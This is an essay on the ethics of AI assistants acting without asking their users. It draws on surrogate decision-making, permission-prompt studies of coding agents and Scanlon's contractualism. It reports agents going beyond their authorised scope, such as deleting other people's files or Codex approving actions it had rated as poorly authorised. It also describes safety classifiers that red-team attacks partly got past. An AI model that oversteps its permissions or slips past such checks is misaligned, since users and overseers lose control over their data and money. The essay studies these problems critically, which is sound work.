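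Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients answered questions about imagined illnesses while their surrogates, the people who would decide for them, tried to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that the review covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired responses. More than 90% of the scenarios were about treatment to save or prolong life. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin appointed by law, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand made no significant difference.

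Even a high score can be misleading. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of 200 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug for stroke 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always answering "yes" would have been correct 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused. Doctors most need to hear from families about unusual refusals, and the score hardly measures whether families can predict them.

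In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical model, the "patient preference predictor", to help estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, the model would use survey data from large numbers of people on their characteristics, attitudes and treatment choices. Treatment preferences vary with traits such as age, religion and occupation.

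Starke and colleagues have since built working models, reported in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They trained one on demographic data, one on data likely to appear in medical records, and one on richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the person's own partner at predicting whether that person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped, though the partners were not very accurate. The best model was 70.6% accurate, hardly above the 68% in the review, and the models predicted only this one kind of decision.

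The usual objection is that such a prediction isn't the patient's own view. Suppose Margaret is a retired teacher with advanced heart failure, and 80% of such patients would refuse a ventilator. She may be one of the 20% who wouldn't. Even if she isn't, the prediction isn't based on anything she thought about ventilators. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes this as a worry about autonomy, since decisions about a patient should reflect her own values rather than broad correlations with race, age or wealth.

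Emergency doctors constantly rely on group evidence, so it must sometimes be acceptable. A doctor who gives blood to a stranger assumes that she wants to live, as most people do. That assumption is reasonable because almost everyone shares that wish and because the doctor will drop it at once if there is a card in her purse refusing blood. A prediction about Margaret's ventilator has much weaker support, and her doctors should be at least as ready to drop it if her son remembers something she said.

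Group data can also misrepresent the group. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes this partly to cultural differences and partly to historical mistrust, and notes that medical records often fail to document what marginalised patients want. A model trained on such records could mistake distrust of a hospital for a wish to be resuscitated.

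To meet the objection, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed training a language model on the individual patient's own data in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They had not finished and formally tested a prototype by April 2026. They are optimistic partly because, in a study outside medicine, a language model given interviews with people predicted their attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on the treatment choices of 50 synthetic cancer patients, generated from real patients' answers. Such a test can measure how well a model extends a pattern of choices, but not whether it would detect that illness had changed somebody's mind.

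A personalised prediction would at least be about Margaret, but it would still not be her decision. Nobody could fully check it, since she can't confirm it now and might answer differently after recovering. It could serve as one piece of evidence for the people who have to decide, and surrogates seem to want to use it that way. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using predictors, but many thought surrogates should decide how to use them.

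Earp and colleagues report one suggestion that avoids most of these difficulties. The predictor would draft an advance directive while the patient is still well, and she would correct and approve it. Even if the draft is a poor guess, the version she signs is her own refusal or consent.

### Organ donation by default

The law in Austria, where Di Nucci's Anna and Lena died in their car crash, treats most adults as consenting to organ donation unless they have opted out. English law has done the same since 2020. This is called presumed consent, or "deemed consent" in England's statute.

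Whether silence under such a rule could be real consent depends first on how many people know the rule. Suppose 80 of 100 adults know it, and 20 of those 80 opt out. That leaves 80 silent adults, 20 of whom have never heard of the rule, so a quarter of the presumed donors can't have meant anything by their silence. This is higher than the one-fifth of all adults who don't know the rule, because only people who know it opt out. Some of the other 60 may be like Lena, who was still thinking about it. English law exempts adults who had long been unable to understand the rule before they died, which makes sense if silence is supposed to express consent. It doesn't exempt capable adults who never heard of the rule.

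The rule is easier to defend as a default. Organs save lives, the dead no longer need them, and the law needs some rule for people who left no instructions. Whichever default it adopts will go against what some of them wanted. This defence works without claiming that they agreed, but only if refusing is easy and doctors listen to relatives who know that the dead person objected. It does little to justify a company's choice of default for its customers, who are alive and can be asked.

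### The frozen account

The woman having the four-hour operation can't be asked about the money leaving her account. If nobody with authority over the account is available, her assistant's position resembles Shulman's before the nurse found the card. Most people would want somebody to stop a thief from emptying their account, but these transfers may not be theft. She knew she would be in hospital and might have scheduled payments to a new builder the night before.

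The urgency depends on who ordered the transfers. Under German payment rules, if a thief ordered them, her bank must normally refund the money by the end of the business day after it learns that they were unauthorised. If she ordered them herself because a caller had tricked her, that refund rule doesn't apply, and a customer generally can't revoke a payment order once the bank has received it. The assistant may not be able to tell which has happened. A short hold protects her if she was tricked, and if the transfers are legitimate, it delays her builder's payment by an afternoon.

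That justifies holding payments to the unfamiliar payee and alerting the bank, but not stopping the rent. She arranged the rent payment herself, so the assistant knows she wants it paid, and nothing about the suspicious transfers suggests that she has changed her mind. If the assistant can block the one payee, freezing the whole account would go against her known wishes for no good reason. If the bank offers only a complete freeze, the assistant may use it when she could lose far more than late rent would cost her, since an empty account wouldn't pay the rent either. For two transfers of $30, it should leave the account alone and wait.

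It should also look for someone who can decide. A husband who shares the account, or a person with power of attorney, may be able to decide for her. Her sister probably can't, but she might recognise the builder's name. Similarly, the court in *Malette* treated the daughter's objections as confirming what her mother wanted rather than as a decision of her own.

The hold should end when the owner can decide, or earlier if the bank or someone with authority over the account takes charge. Anaesthetic wears off gradually, and hospitals commonly advise patients not to make important decisions for the rest of the day. But she may be able to answer "Did you send these?" well before she is fit to review her finances. If complications keep her unconscious for weeks, she needs a person with legal authority to act for her, like the long-term patients who need a guardian, and the assistant doesn't become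 the manager of her money.

When she wakes, the assistant should tell her what it saw, what it blocked and when, and that the rent has not gone out. If it reports only the fraud it stopped, she may thank it without knowing what she is approving. It should then do as she decides. It may warn her that the payee still looks suspicious, but if she understands the warning and still wants the money sent, the emergency no longer justifies refusing. If the landlord charges a late fee that a narrower hold would have avoided, the company behind the assistant should pay it.

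The operation had probably been in her calendar for weeks. If the first odd transfer appeared at breakfast, the assistant should have asked her about it then. If it waited until she was under anaesthetic, it would be acting like the doctor who waits for a refusing patient to pass out. Even with no sign of trouble, it could have drafted an instruction the evening before to hold payments over $500 to anyone new and let the rent go through, much as a predictor might draft an advance directive. She could have changed the figure, added her builder's name and approved it in a minute.

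## Whether a good prediction can replace a question

Unlike the woman under anaesthetic, most users can answer their assistant within minutes. Suppose an assistant could reach its user but acts without asking because it predicts that she would say yes. Its developer might argue that she approves requests without reading them because she gets so many, so a good prediction would serve her better than her own answers do.

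### When answers become reflexes

Most of the evidence comes from programmers, because coding agents ask for permission far more often than other assistants. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure doesn't prove that users are careless, since careful users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were fine. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently can say no when asked about the direction of the work rather than a single command.

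Many users have found ways to stop the questions. About half of the active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval, typically to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, some of them also among the 80, prompts that didn't make clear what the user was approving played a part. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

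In Salerno and colleagues' survey of programmers, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

Asking people more often can protect them less if their attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this result by modelling a reviewer's attention as a limited budget that every request draws on, rather than by observing people. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, suggests only as a hypothesis that they review requests less closely as the number in a session grows.

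### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

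The published totals give the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Adding a human reviewer to auto mode would have caught six more dangerous commands out of 1,053. Unlike the classifier, the testers also got worse as their sessions went on.

Anthropic then examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action that caused it. Actions the user had not explicitly requested caused serious harm, such as the deletion of rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

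Both comparisons have weaknesses. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. A programmer who might lose a month's work would perhaps read more closely, although the testers knew that someone was evaluating them. In the real sessions, nobody assigned users to a mode at random, so the people who used auto mode may have differed in skill or in the work they did. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

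Anthropic was also assessing its own product, in the announcement that made it the default, and has a commercial interest in long, uninterrupted sessions. But outsiders ran some of the tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, devised attacks to get past the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Still, these weaknesses can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%. For clearly dangerous commands, a filter very probably protects people better than a long series of prompts.

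People do better when the questions are few and readable. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action, each described in plain language, stopped 59.6% of the actions that went too far. The money and messages were imaginary, and a lounge pass is less alarming than a command that destroys data. But the result suggests that reflexive approval depends partly on how many questions a developer asks and how they are worded.

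### Predicting what someone would answer

Auto mode's classifier judges actions and is not designed to predict whether a particular user would say yes. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) attempted that harder task in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant, and gave each 20 questions about sharing data with tools such as a travel booking service or a bank. For each item of data, participants could choose "always share", "never share", or yes or no for now and be asked again next time.

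The predictor combined two methods. The first gave a language model the person's earlier answers and some background, such as age and attitude to privacy. The second, which shopping sites use to recommend products, found people whose previous answers were similar. Together they predicted 85.1% of answers correctly, and 94.4% on the roughly one-quarter of requests where the predictor's confidence was highest.

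About 69% of the answers in the test were "always share", so a program that always said yes would have scored about 69%, which makes the predictor's 85.1% less impressive. Without any of the person's earlier answers, the predictor scored 66.9%, slightly worse than always saying yes. Its mistakes also matter more than the overall score suggests, because it would have shared 15.2% of the items that people had said never to share, or around 350 of 2,319.

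The test also left out the most common answer, because Wu and colleagues scored only "always" and "never". On average, participants chose "always share" for 34% of the data an assistant needed, "never share" for 11%, and wanted the assistant to ask next time for the remaining 55%. A program may correctly predict that a participant who wants to be asked will say yes, but acting on that prediction without asking goes against her stated preference.

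Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, reanalysed the same data, counting only "always share" as permission to share automatically. They noted that the other answers don't mean the person would refuse if asked. They then tested their model on 51 people who were not in its training data. Given one request that had been approved for automatic sharing and one that had not, the model would rank the approved one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An assistant with a new user must also make predictions about someone unfamiliar, and 68% is a weak basis for sending that person's passport to anyone.

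### The arithmetic of asking

Even a much more accurate predictor would not settle when an AI system should ask. A predictor that approved every request in Claude Code would match 97% of users' answers but would stop nothing. To judge a predictor, a developer has to know how many of the refusals it correctly predicts.

Small error rates also add up. If each prediction has a 97% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance of making no mistakes in 100 actions is 0.97^100, or about 5%. At 99% accuracy, it is 37%. Raising it to 95% requires each prediction to be right about 99.95% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, since a predictor that misjudges one email to a user's ex-husband will probably misjudge the next. Clustering makes it more likely that a set of 100 actions has no mistakes, but the other sets contain more of them, and the average at 97% accuracy is still three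 per 100 actions.

Some mistakes hardly matter, so a developer should compare what a question costs with what it might save. Let *p* be the chance that the user would refuse, *L* the loss to her if the assistant acts anyway, and *c* the cost of asking. Asking pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an assistant wants to move a newsletter into a folder, and there is a 3% chance that its user would object. Moving it back would take her half a minute, which costs her 25 cents if her time is worth $30 an hour. The expected loss from not asking is 3% of that, or 0.75 cents. Answering a question would take her ten seconds, or about eight cents of her time, so asking costs roughly eleven times what it saves.

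Now suppose the assistant wants to buy her a nonrefundable $400 flight. With the same 3% chance of refusal, the expected loss is $12. The question still costs eight cents, and would be worth asking even if it broke her concentration and she lost ten minutes. At this refusal rate, a ten-second question is worth asking whenever the possible loss is more than about $2.80.

This assumes that she reads the question. If she would catch only 13.6% of the purchases she doesn't want, the rate at which the testers caught dangerous commands, asking about the flight saves an average of $1.63 rather than $12. That is still about twenty times the cost of asking. But asking about newsletters gets her into the habit of tapping "Allow", which makes her more likely to approve a flight she doesn't want. Reflexive approval is therefore a good reason to drop questions about low-stakes actions, and dropping them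 makes questions about high-stakes actions more effective. Prediction helps because an assistant that can estimate *p* for each action can save its questions for the actions she might refuse.

The formula leaves out who bears the loss. The developer chooses when the assistant asks, and benefits when its product works without interruptions. The user loses the $400 if the flight is unwanted. A developer that had to refund unwanted flights would have a reason to estimate the chance of refusal more carefully.

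It also treats each decision separately. A human secretary who misreads "find me something for Friday" as permission to pay makes the mistake for one employer. If a model serving ten million people misreads it, the model can repeat the mistake wherever someone types those words, perhaps for days before anybody notices. Averages can also hide who is harmed. A refusal rate of 3% might mean that everyone refuses three requests in a hundred, or that three people in a hundred refuse every request. In the second case, a program that always assumes consent overrides the same people every time.

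Finally, the formula counts a loss only when the prediction is wrong. If the user would have agreed to the flight, it counts no loss, even though the assistant spent her money without asking. Enoch would say the assistant has denied her sovereignty, the final say over what is hers to decide. Raising *L* doesn't help, because *L* applies only when she would have refused.

### Protection and permission

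A bank's fraud filter probably catches more stolen-card payments than customers would by checking every payment themselves. But a payment getting past the filter doesn't mean the customer agreed to it, and the bank may not buy things for her just because it doesn't consider the purchases fraudulent. Similarly, Anthropic's data may show that people are safer with a good filter than with a hundred prompts a day, but an action can be safe even if the user hasn't permitted it.

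*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic permission checks in three coding agents on tasks such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files. For each task, a benchmark specified what the agent was allowed to change. The checks approved 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions that Claude Code proposed, 28 of 35 in Qwen Code and 78 of 84 in OpenAI's Codex. In one example, a user asked the agent to remove old experiment files, and it proposed deleting someone else's files.

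This is consistent with the 89% in Anthropic's test. The planted commands there were clearly dangerous, whereas deleting old files is ordinary housekeeping unless they belong to a colleague. The benchmark was also deliberately ambiguous. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read while working, so the checks had no way to detect the violation. Stronger models didn't reliably help, since judging risk better doesn't reveal an unstated rule.

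Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, found something similar in 50 real sessions from six developers. They identified 291 moments when an agent went beyond what its user had authorised, for instance by deleting a folder in one project when the user had approved work in another. When they replayed the sessions through auto mode, it let 285 of the 291 pass. Li and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, because auto mode looks for inherently risky operations and doesn't track what each user has agreed to.

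Li and colleagues did have their own alternative to promote, a tool called ConLeash. It lets a user approve a bounded set of actions, such as reading any file in the sales folder, and asks again only when the agent crosses that boundary. Sixteen people tried it alongside ordinary prompts. The researchers then described a case in which auto mode would approve an action as safe and ConLeash would ask the user. All 16 trusted ConLeash. One explained that it was "better to be bothered than have catastrophic consequences".

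The evidence is weak, because it comes from sixteen people who had just tried a tool and were answering its designers' questions about an imagined conflict, but their reasons are interesting. Some objected that auto mode applies a general standard of safety, while ConLeash keeps to limits they had set for their own data. Fourteen said they would use auto mode only when little was at stake, which is roughly when, by the arithmetic, not asking is better.

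A developer could fairly object that prompts don't produce much permission either. Someone who taps "Allow" for the fiftieth time without reading may technically consent, but she has little idea what she is allowing, so replacing her taps with a good filter seems to take little from her. However, this shows only that the developer had less permission than it thought, and a filter doesn't supply the missing permission. The objection also weakens the case for prediction, because a predictor trained on her taps learns what she approves when she isn't reading.

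Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tend to offer automated checks as the only alternative to constant requests. A developer could instead ask the user at the start what the agent may do, and then use the checks to catch dangerous actions within those limits. Claude Code's users already reject two plans in five, so they seem quite willing to answer that kind of question.

### Consenting to be predicted

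People sometimes expressly permit what the developer wants to do, which is to act on a prediction of their answer. A woman going into a long meeting might tell her secretary, "If you're sure I'd say yes, just do it." Her consent comes from what she said, and the secretary's prediction only helps to decide which actions it covers. A user can give an assistant the same permission.

Her sentence has two readings, though. She may be permitting only what she would actually approve, in which case an action she would have refused was never permitted, however confident the assistant was. Or she may be accepting the risk of mistakes by permitting whatever the assistant predicts she would approve. Developers will naturally prefer the second reading, but they can fairly rely on it only if they tell her how large the risk is. Overall accuracy is the wrong figure to give her, because someone might readily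 accept an assistant described as "85% accurate" but reconsider on learning that it would share about 15 in every 100 things she never wants shared.

Suppose the man with the unused language course wants to give this kind of consent. He might write:

> Until 30 June, you may cancel any subscription under $20 a month that I haven't used for 90 days, if you think I'd agree and I could restart it at the same price. Never cancel anything to do with my family without asking. Tell me the same day. If you get it wrong, the company pays what it costs to restart.

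This limits the kind of action and the possible loss, reserves some decisions for him however confident the assistant is, and settles who pays for mistakes. It also expires on a set date, so he can reconsider once he has seen how well the assistant guesses. He might add which of his records the assistant may use for its predictions, since he may be happy for it to read his bank statements but not his messages to his son. Under these terms, the assistant would have had to ask him about the Portuguese lessons if it knew why he had signed up. If it didn't know, his exception for family would have given it a reason to check first.

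Stating limits changes what agents do. The checks originally let through 67–92% of violations of unstated limits, depending on the product. After Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request specifying what the agent could touch, the checks let through 8–26% of those violations and blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. However, the researchers took their sentences from the benchmark's answer key, while real users have to work out their limits themselves.

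The user's limits also have to override the system's own judgment of what is harmless. In one run with the limits stated, Codex approved 16 actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorised, nearly always because it judged their effects to be small or reversible. If a user has written "never without asking", the assistant needs to ask even when it is sure the action is harmless.

Many people may not want to give standing consent. One group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing things, deleting things and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When asked under those rules about actions beyond the task, they approved 133 of 199. A prediction of yes would usually have been right, but these people had specifically said they wanted to be asked. The categories were very broad,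 and people might have chosen "allow" for narrower ones. Yan suggests that after a user approves several messages to the same person, an assistant could propose a rule for that person and let the user confirm it. The assistant would then be using its prediction to word a question that the user still answers.

A company still has to ask a user whether it may predict her answers, because predicting that she would agree is another guess about an answer she hasn't given. People differ on this. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22.4% refused blanket permissions and preferred a request each time, while 20.6% approved requests by default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan by November 2026. Both kinds of programmer therefore start with the same setting, so it doesn't show which kind a particular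 user is.

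## Which rules for acting unasked nobody could reasonably reject

A company that sets one default for all users can't defend it by pointing to what a particular user would have chosen, because others would have chosen differently. It needs a defence it could offer all of them, including those the default suits least. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon built a theory of right and wrong around this kind of defence in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). His formula, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Contractualism*, is roughly that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles for regulating behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject.

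### Reasons rather than agreement

The test of reasonable rejection applies to general principles, and anyone whom a principle would affect may object to it. The objection must be reasonable given other people's objections to the alternatives. People often mistake this for hypothetical consent, but an assistant can't pass the test just by showing that its user would have accepted what it did. A user might accept an assistant that passes her colleagues' messages to its maker, and a colleague might stubbornly refuse to let it move a lunch, but neither response shows whether people could reasonably reject the principle behind the act.

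In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, a paper he presented at New York University in October 2025, Scanlon somewhat regrets having called his view "contractualism". The name suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement between the people affected. He thinks morality rests on facts about the reasons they have to accept or reject principles.

A rule that nobody could reasonably reject may permit an act, but it doesn't show that the person affected has consented. A passer-by may pull a drowning stranger out of a pond without his consent, because nobody could reasonably accept the risk of drowning to spare passers-by a little trouble. The test of reasonable rejection can also show when consent is needed. Everyone has good reason to reject a principle that lets people borrow a neighbour's car whenever it is idle, so borrowers have to ask. Scanlon explains in a similar way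 why a promise must be voluntary. People want to choose whether to promise because the choice protects them from commitments they don't want. This explanation doesn't need to assume that consent has a moral significance of its own.

To decide whether an objection is reasonable, Scanlon compares people's complaints one at a time. A person can't reasonably reject a principle that burdens her if every alternative would burden somebody else more. Small complaints from many people don't add up to outweigh one person's serious complaint. A developer therefore can't justify losing one user's savings by pointing out that ten million others each saved ten seconds.

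Complaints can also be about how a principle treats people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lawn survives if nine people in ten keep off it, and a rule lets only a privileged racial minority walk there. Someone outside that minority can reject the rule even if she would rather nobody walked on the grass, because it grants privileges based on race. A user might have a milder complaint of this kind if a company asks its large customers before changing a default but doesn't ask her. The company may have a fair reason for the difference, but showing that the new default did her no harm is not enough to answer her complaint.

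People also want to know what others won't do. In Scanlon's example of privacy, we want nobody to intrude on our home or private life, and we also want justified confidence that nobody will, which he calls "security", borrowing John Stuart Mill's word. A woman whose assistant has never sent an embarrassing email can still object to a rule under which it might send one. But she can't base her objection on a right to control her mailbox, because Scanlon wants to explain why such rights matter, and assuming them would be circular. She has to say why she needs that control, which is easy to do for a mailbox.

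### Why a warning can be enough

One reason to object to a principle is that it leaves a person no choice about what happens to her. Voorhoeve's *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* discusses Scanlon's account of the value of having such a choice. In Scanlon's main example, officials have to move hazardous material out of a town. They fence off the site, remove the material carefully and warn residents to stay indoors because the dust would damage their lungs. One woman hears the warning but goes to look out of curiosity. A man takes his usual walk because the warning never reached him, despite the officials' efforts. Both are harmed.

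Scanlon thinks people want choices partly because choosing usually helps them get what they want. A choice can also express something about the person, as when she picks a present herself, and being denied one can suggest that she isn't competent to make it. In the waste case he counts only the practical benefit, so he treats the warning, like the fence, as a way of making injury less likely. If the officials have put a resident in a good enough position to avoid the harm, she has no valid complaint about the result. The curious woman was in that position, but the man wasn't, because what happened to him never depended on how he responded to a warning.

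On this account, the woman has no complaint even though she never consented to lung damage. Scanlon says the same of someone who hears the warning, forgets it and goes out to exercise. That person never decided to take the risk but had a fair chance to avoid it. Scanlon contrasts this with what he calls the Forfeiture view, on which people lose their complaint by knowingly choosing the dangerous option.

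A warning alone doesn't give people a fair chance, because some will always respond badly to it. The officials also had to fence the site and remove the material carefully. A choice is also worth less to someone who is likely to make it badly. Scanlon thinks a fourteen-year-old could reasonably reject a principle that held him to a long-term contract he had signed without adult guidance, because although many people his age choose wisely, too many don't.

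Voorhoeve objects that Scanlon judges the curious woman's position by what warnings do for people in general, even though this warning made her worse off. Scanlon's reason is that tailoring principles to each person's circumstances would be burdensome and leave people unsure what they owed one another. Voorhoeve replies that even without knowing who she is, the officials can predict that a plain warning will tempt somebody to the site. Governments already use this sort of knowledge when they put vivid pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets.

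The Forfeiture view has a worse problem. Suppose the officials can cover the material during its removal, so that breathing the dust causes only a week's cough, but the cover costs so much that they can no longer warn everyone. The curious woman will stay at home, since there is nothing to see, but one unwarned man will get the cough. On the Forfeiture view, the officials should leave the material uncovered and warn everyone, because the woman couldn't complain about her ruined lungs, while the man could complain about his cough. Voorhoeve would use the cover, arguing that people have a claim to protection from their own bad choices as well as from harms they can't avoid. He thinks the value of a choice depends on what it lets a person achieve and how likely she is to choose well.

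### What an opt-out is worth

Suppose a company turns on a feature that cancels unused subscriptions, emails its 10,000 users about it and lets them switch it off. It knows from earlier launches that about 3,000 of them won't open the email. Like the man on his walk, those users can't make use of the switch until they find out about it. Others will mean to switch the feature off and forget. A few will read the email, leave the feature on because the savings appeal to them, and lose a subscription they wanted. The company doesn't know which users these will be, but if Voorhoeve is right, it must still take account of how many there will be.

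An opt-out can leave a user with no grounds for complaint even if she hasn't consented. Her assistant might start filing newsletters in a separate folder, with a clear message telling her how to stop it. If she forgets to, she can hardly complain, even if her silence doesn't meet Simmons's conditions for tacit consent. The company should defend itself by saying that she had a good chance to avoid a small nuisance, without claiming that she agreed.

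The comparison with the waste supports the company less when more is at stake. Voorhoeve assumes that the officials had an overwhelming case for moving the material and couldn't do it without endangering people outdoors. But a company rarely has to turn a feature on. It can ask each user once and leave the feature off for anyone who doesn't answer. So a user who lost something valuable because she missed the email has a plainly stronger complaint than the other users would have about being asked one question.

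If the company uses an opt-out anyway, it needs a safeguard like the fence. It could wait two weeks before finalizing each cancellation, limit the feature to subscriptions that users can restart at the same price, and compensate users for its mistakes. These measures protect people who never use the switch, while making the switch larger mainly helps people who were already looking for it.

### Three rules for an assistant

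Scanlon's test can help to choose between rules for acting unasked, although the verdicts that follow are an application of his theory and not his own view. Leave aside emergencies, which need a rule of their own, and consider three rules for everything else:

1. **Always ask.** The assistant gets its user's approval before every action.
2. **Predict.** The assistant acts whenever it predicts that its user would approve.
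3. **Small steps.** The assistant acts unasked only if the action is minor and reversible, goes against no wish it knows of and affects nobody else's claims. It reports the action at once, and asks about everything else.

Nadia organises volunteers and uses an AI assistant. Leo, one of the volunteers, has never dealt with her assistant. Walter also uses an AI assistant, but since his stroke he can answer only two or three questions a day before he is exhausted. The three have different complaints against each rule.

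| | Nadia, the user | Leo, a third party | Walter, who can't manage many questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always ask** | Sixty ten-second questions a day take about 60 hours a year | The assistant asks Nadia, so her yes is enough to change his Saturday | He stops answering and his bills go unpaid |
| **Predict** | She can't count on anything being as she left it | A guess about Nadia's wishes takes no account of his | He is the least able to notice a wrong guess and correct it |
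| **Small steps** | Little changes pile up, and she has to undo the ones she dislikes | The assistant may not realise that an action affects him | Much of the help he needs, such as paying a large bill, is neither minor nor reversible |

Each question is a small burden on Nadia, but Scanlon points out that a sacrifice which hardly matters once can become a serious burden when a principle requires it again and again. Walter's complaint is stronger, since the rule is supposed to give him control that he can't use. Some people want to approve every step, but they can choose that setting for themselves, so Nadia and Walter can reasonably reject a rule that imposes it on them.

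The prediction rule would get Walter's bills paid and save Nadia most of her 60 hours. She objects that she would lose her security, and that better predictions wouldn't fully restore it. Even if the assistant were nearly always right, she would have to check whether a meeting, a file or a sum of money was still where she had put it. She would also lose choices she values for what they express. If the assistant correctly guesses which present she would pick for her brother and orders it, he gets the same present, but she hasn't chosen it.

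The rule would also undermine some of its own benefits, a problem Scanlon describes using a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. If people had to give up organs whenever someone else would benefit more, White could keep the new one only until such a person came along. This weakens White's grounds for rejecting a principle that lets Grey keep the organ. Similarly, Nadia's assistant might move a meeting with a supplier to Monday because she would like that, and an hour later the supplier's assistant, following the same rule, could move it to Thursday. Neither Nadia nor the supplier could rely on what their own assistant had arranged.

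Leo's complaint alone would defeat the prediction rule, because Nadia can't waive his claims, even if the assistant predicts her answer perfectly. A developer might amend the rule so that the assistant must also predict that Leo would approve. But the assistant would then be guessing about someone it knows from a handful of emails, and Leo, who never chose to use an assistant, would have the same complaint about security as Nadia.

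The small-steps rule answers most of these complaints. Nadia can't lose much from any one action, and she hears about it in time to reverse it. Nobody can take Leo's Saturday without asking him. But Nadia also complains that little changes pile up, so the assistant has to consider whether the total is minor. Moving 400 files is not minor, even if it moves them one at a time. If the assistant can't tell whether Leo has a claim, it should ask.

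Walter still has a serious complaint. If nothing else could help him, his unpaid electricity bill would outweigh Nadia's annoyance at an unwanted change, and she might have to accept the prediction rule. But he can get help without imposing that rule on her. On a good morning, he could permit his assistant to pay the regular bills up to a fixed amount and name his daughter to answer its other questions. He can reasonably insist that the developer let him do this easily, in plain language and at his own pace. If his only choices were small steps and a stream of questions, he could reject the small-steps rule too.

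No rule can define "minor" precisely in advance. Scanlon thinks many moral principles are only schemas, which leave room for judgement. For example, a promise normally binds, but someone may break it to help a person in serious need, and nobody can say beforehand exactly how serious the need must be. In judging an exception, he also considers how far allowing it would weaken people's ability to rely on promises. A similar question arises when an assistant wants to treat a $15 charge as minor. The loss may be small, but if assistants may spend small sums unasked, users can no longer assume that their money won't be spent without their permission.

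People could rely on such a rule more easily if it were common knowledge. Scanlon argues that privacy depends partly on conventions about what others may watch or read, and that breaking a fair and widely accepted convention is wrong even if it does no other damage. Where people need a convention and don't yet have one, he thinks they should help establish it, for instance by saying publicly what they will do, rather than just follow a good rule quietly. If a developer publishes the small-steps rule, Leo can know what Nadia's assistant may do to his plans and hold the company to it, and other developers can adopt the rule.

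### When it would be wrong to refuse

The small-steps rule never lets an assistant act against a wish it knows of, however bad the reasons for that wish. In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (2005), the political philosopher David Estlund notes that threats can make consent void and asks why a refusal should always count, no matter how bad it is. Under his theory of "normative consent", if it would be wrong for someone to refuse another person's authority, her refusal may be void too, and she then has the same duty to obey as if she had consented.

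In Estlund's example, a flight attendant is trying to help the injured after a plane crash. She tells Joe, a passenger, to do as she says, and he refuses. Estlund finds it implausible that Joe could escape her authority by despicably refusing. If she tells him to fetch the bandages, he should normally do it, even if he is right that they should secure fresh water first. Estlund adds that Joe would have the same duty if she had never asked him to agree. His refusal would have had no effect, so she would not have deprived him of a real choice by not asking.

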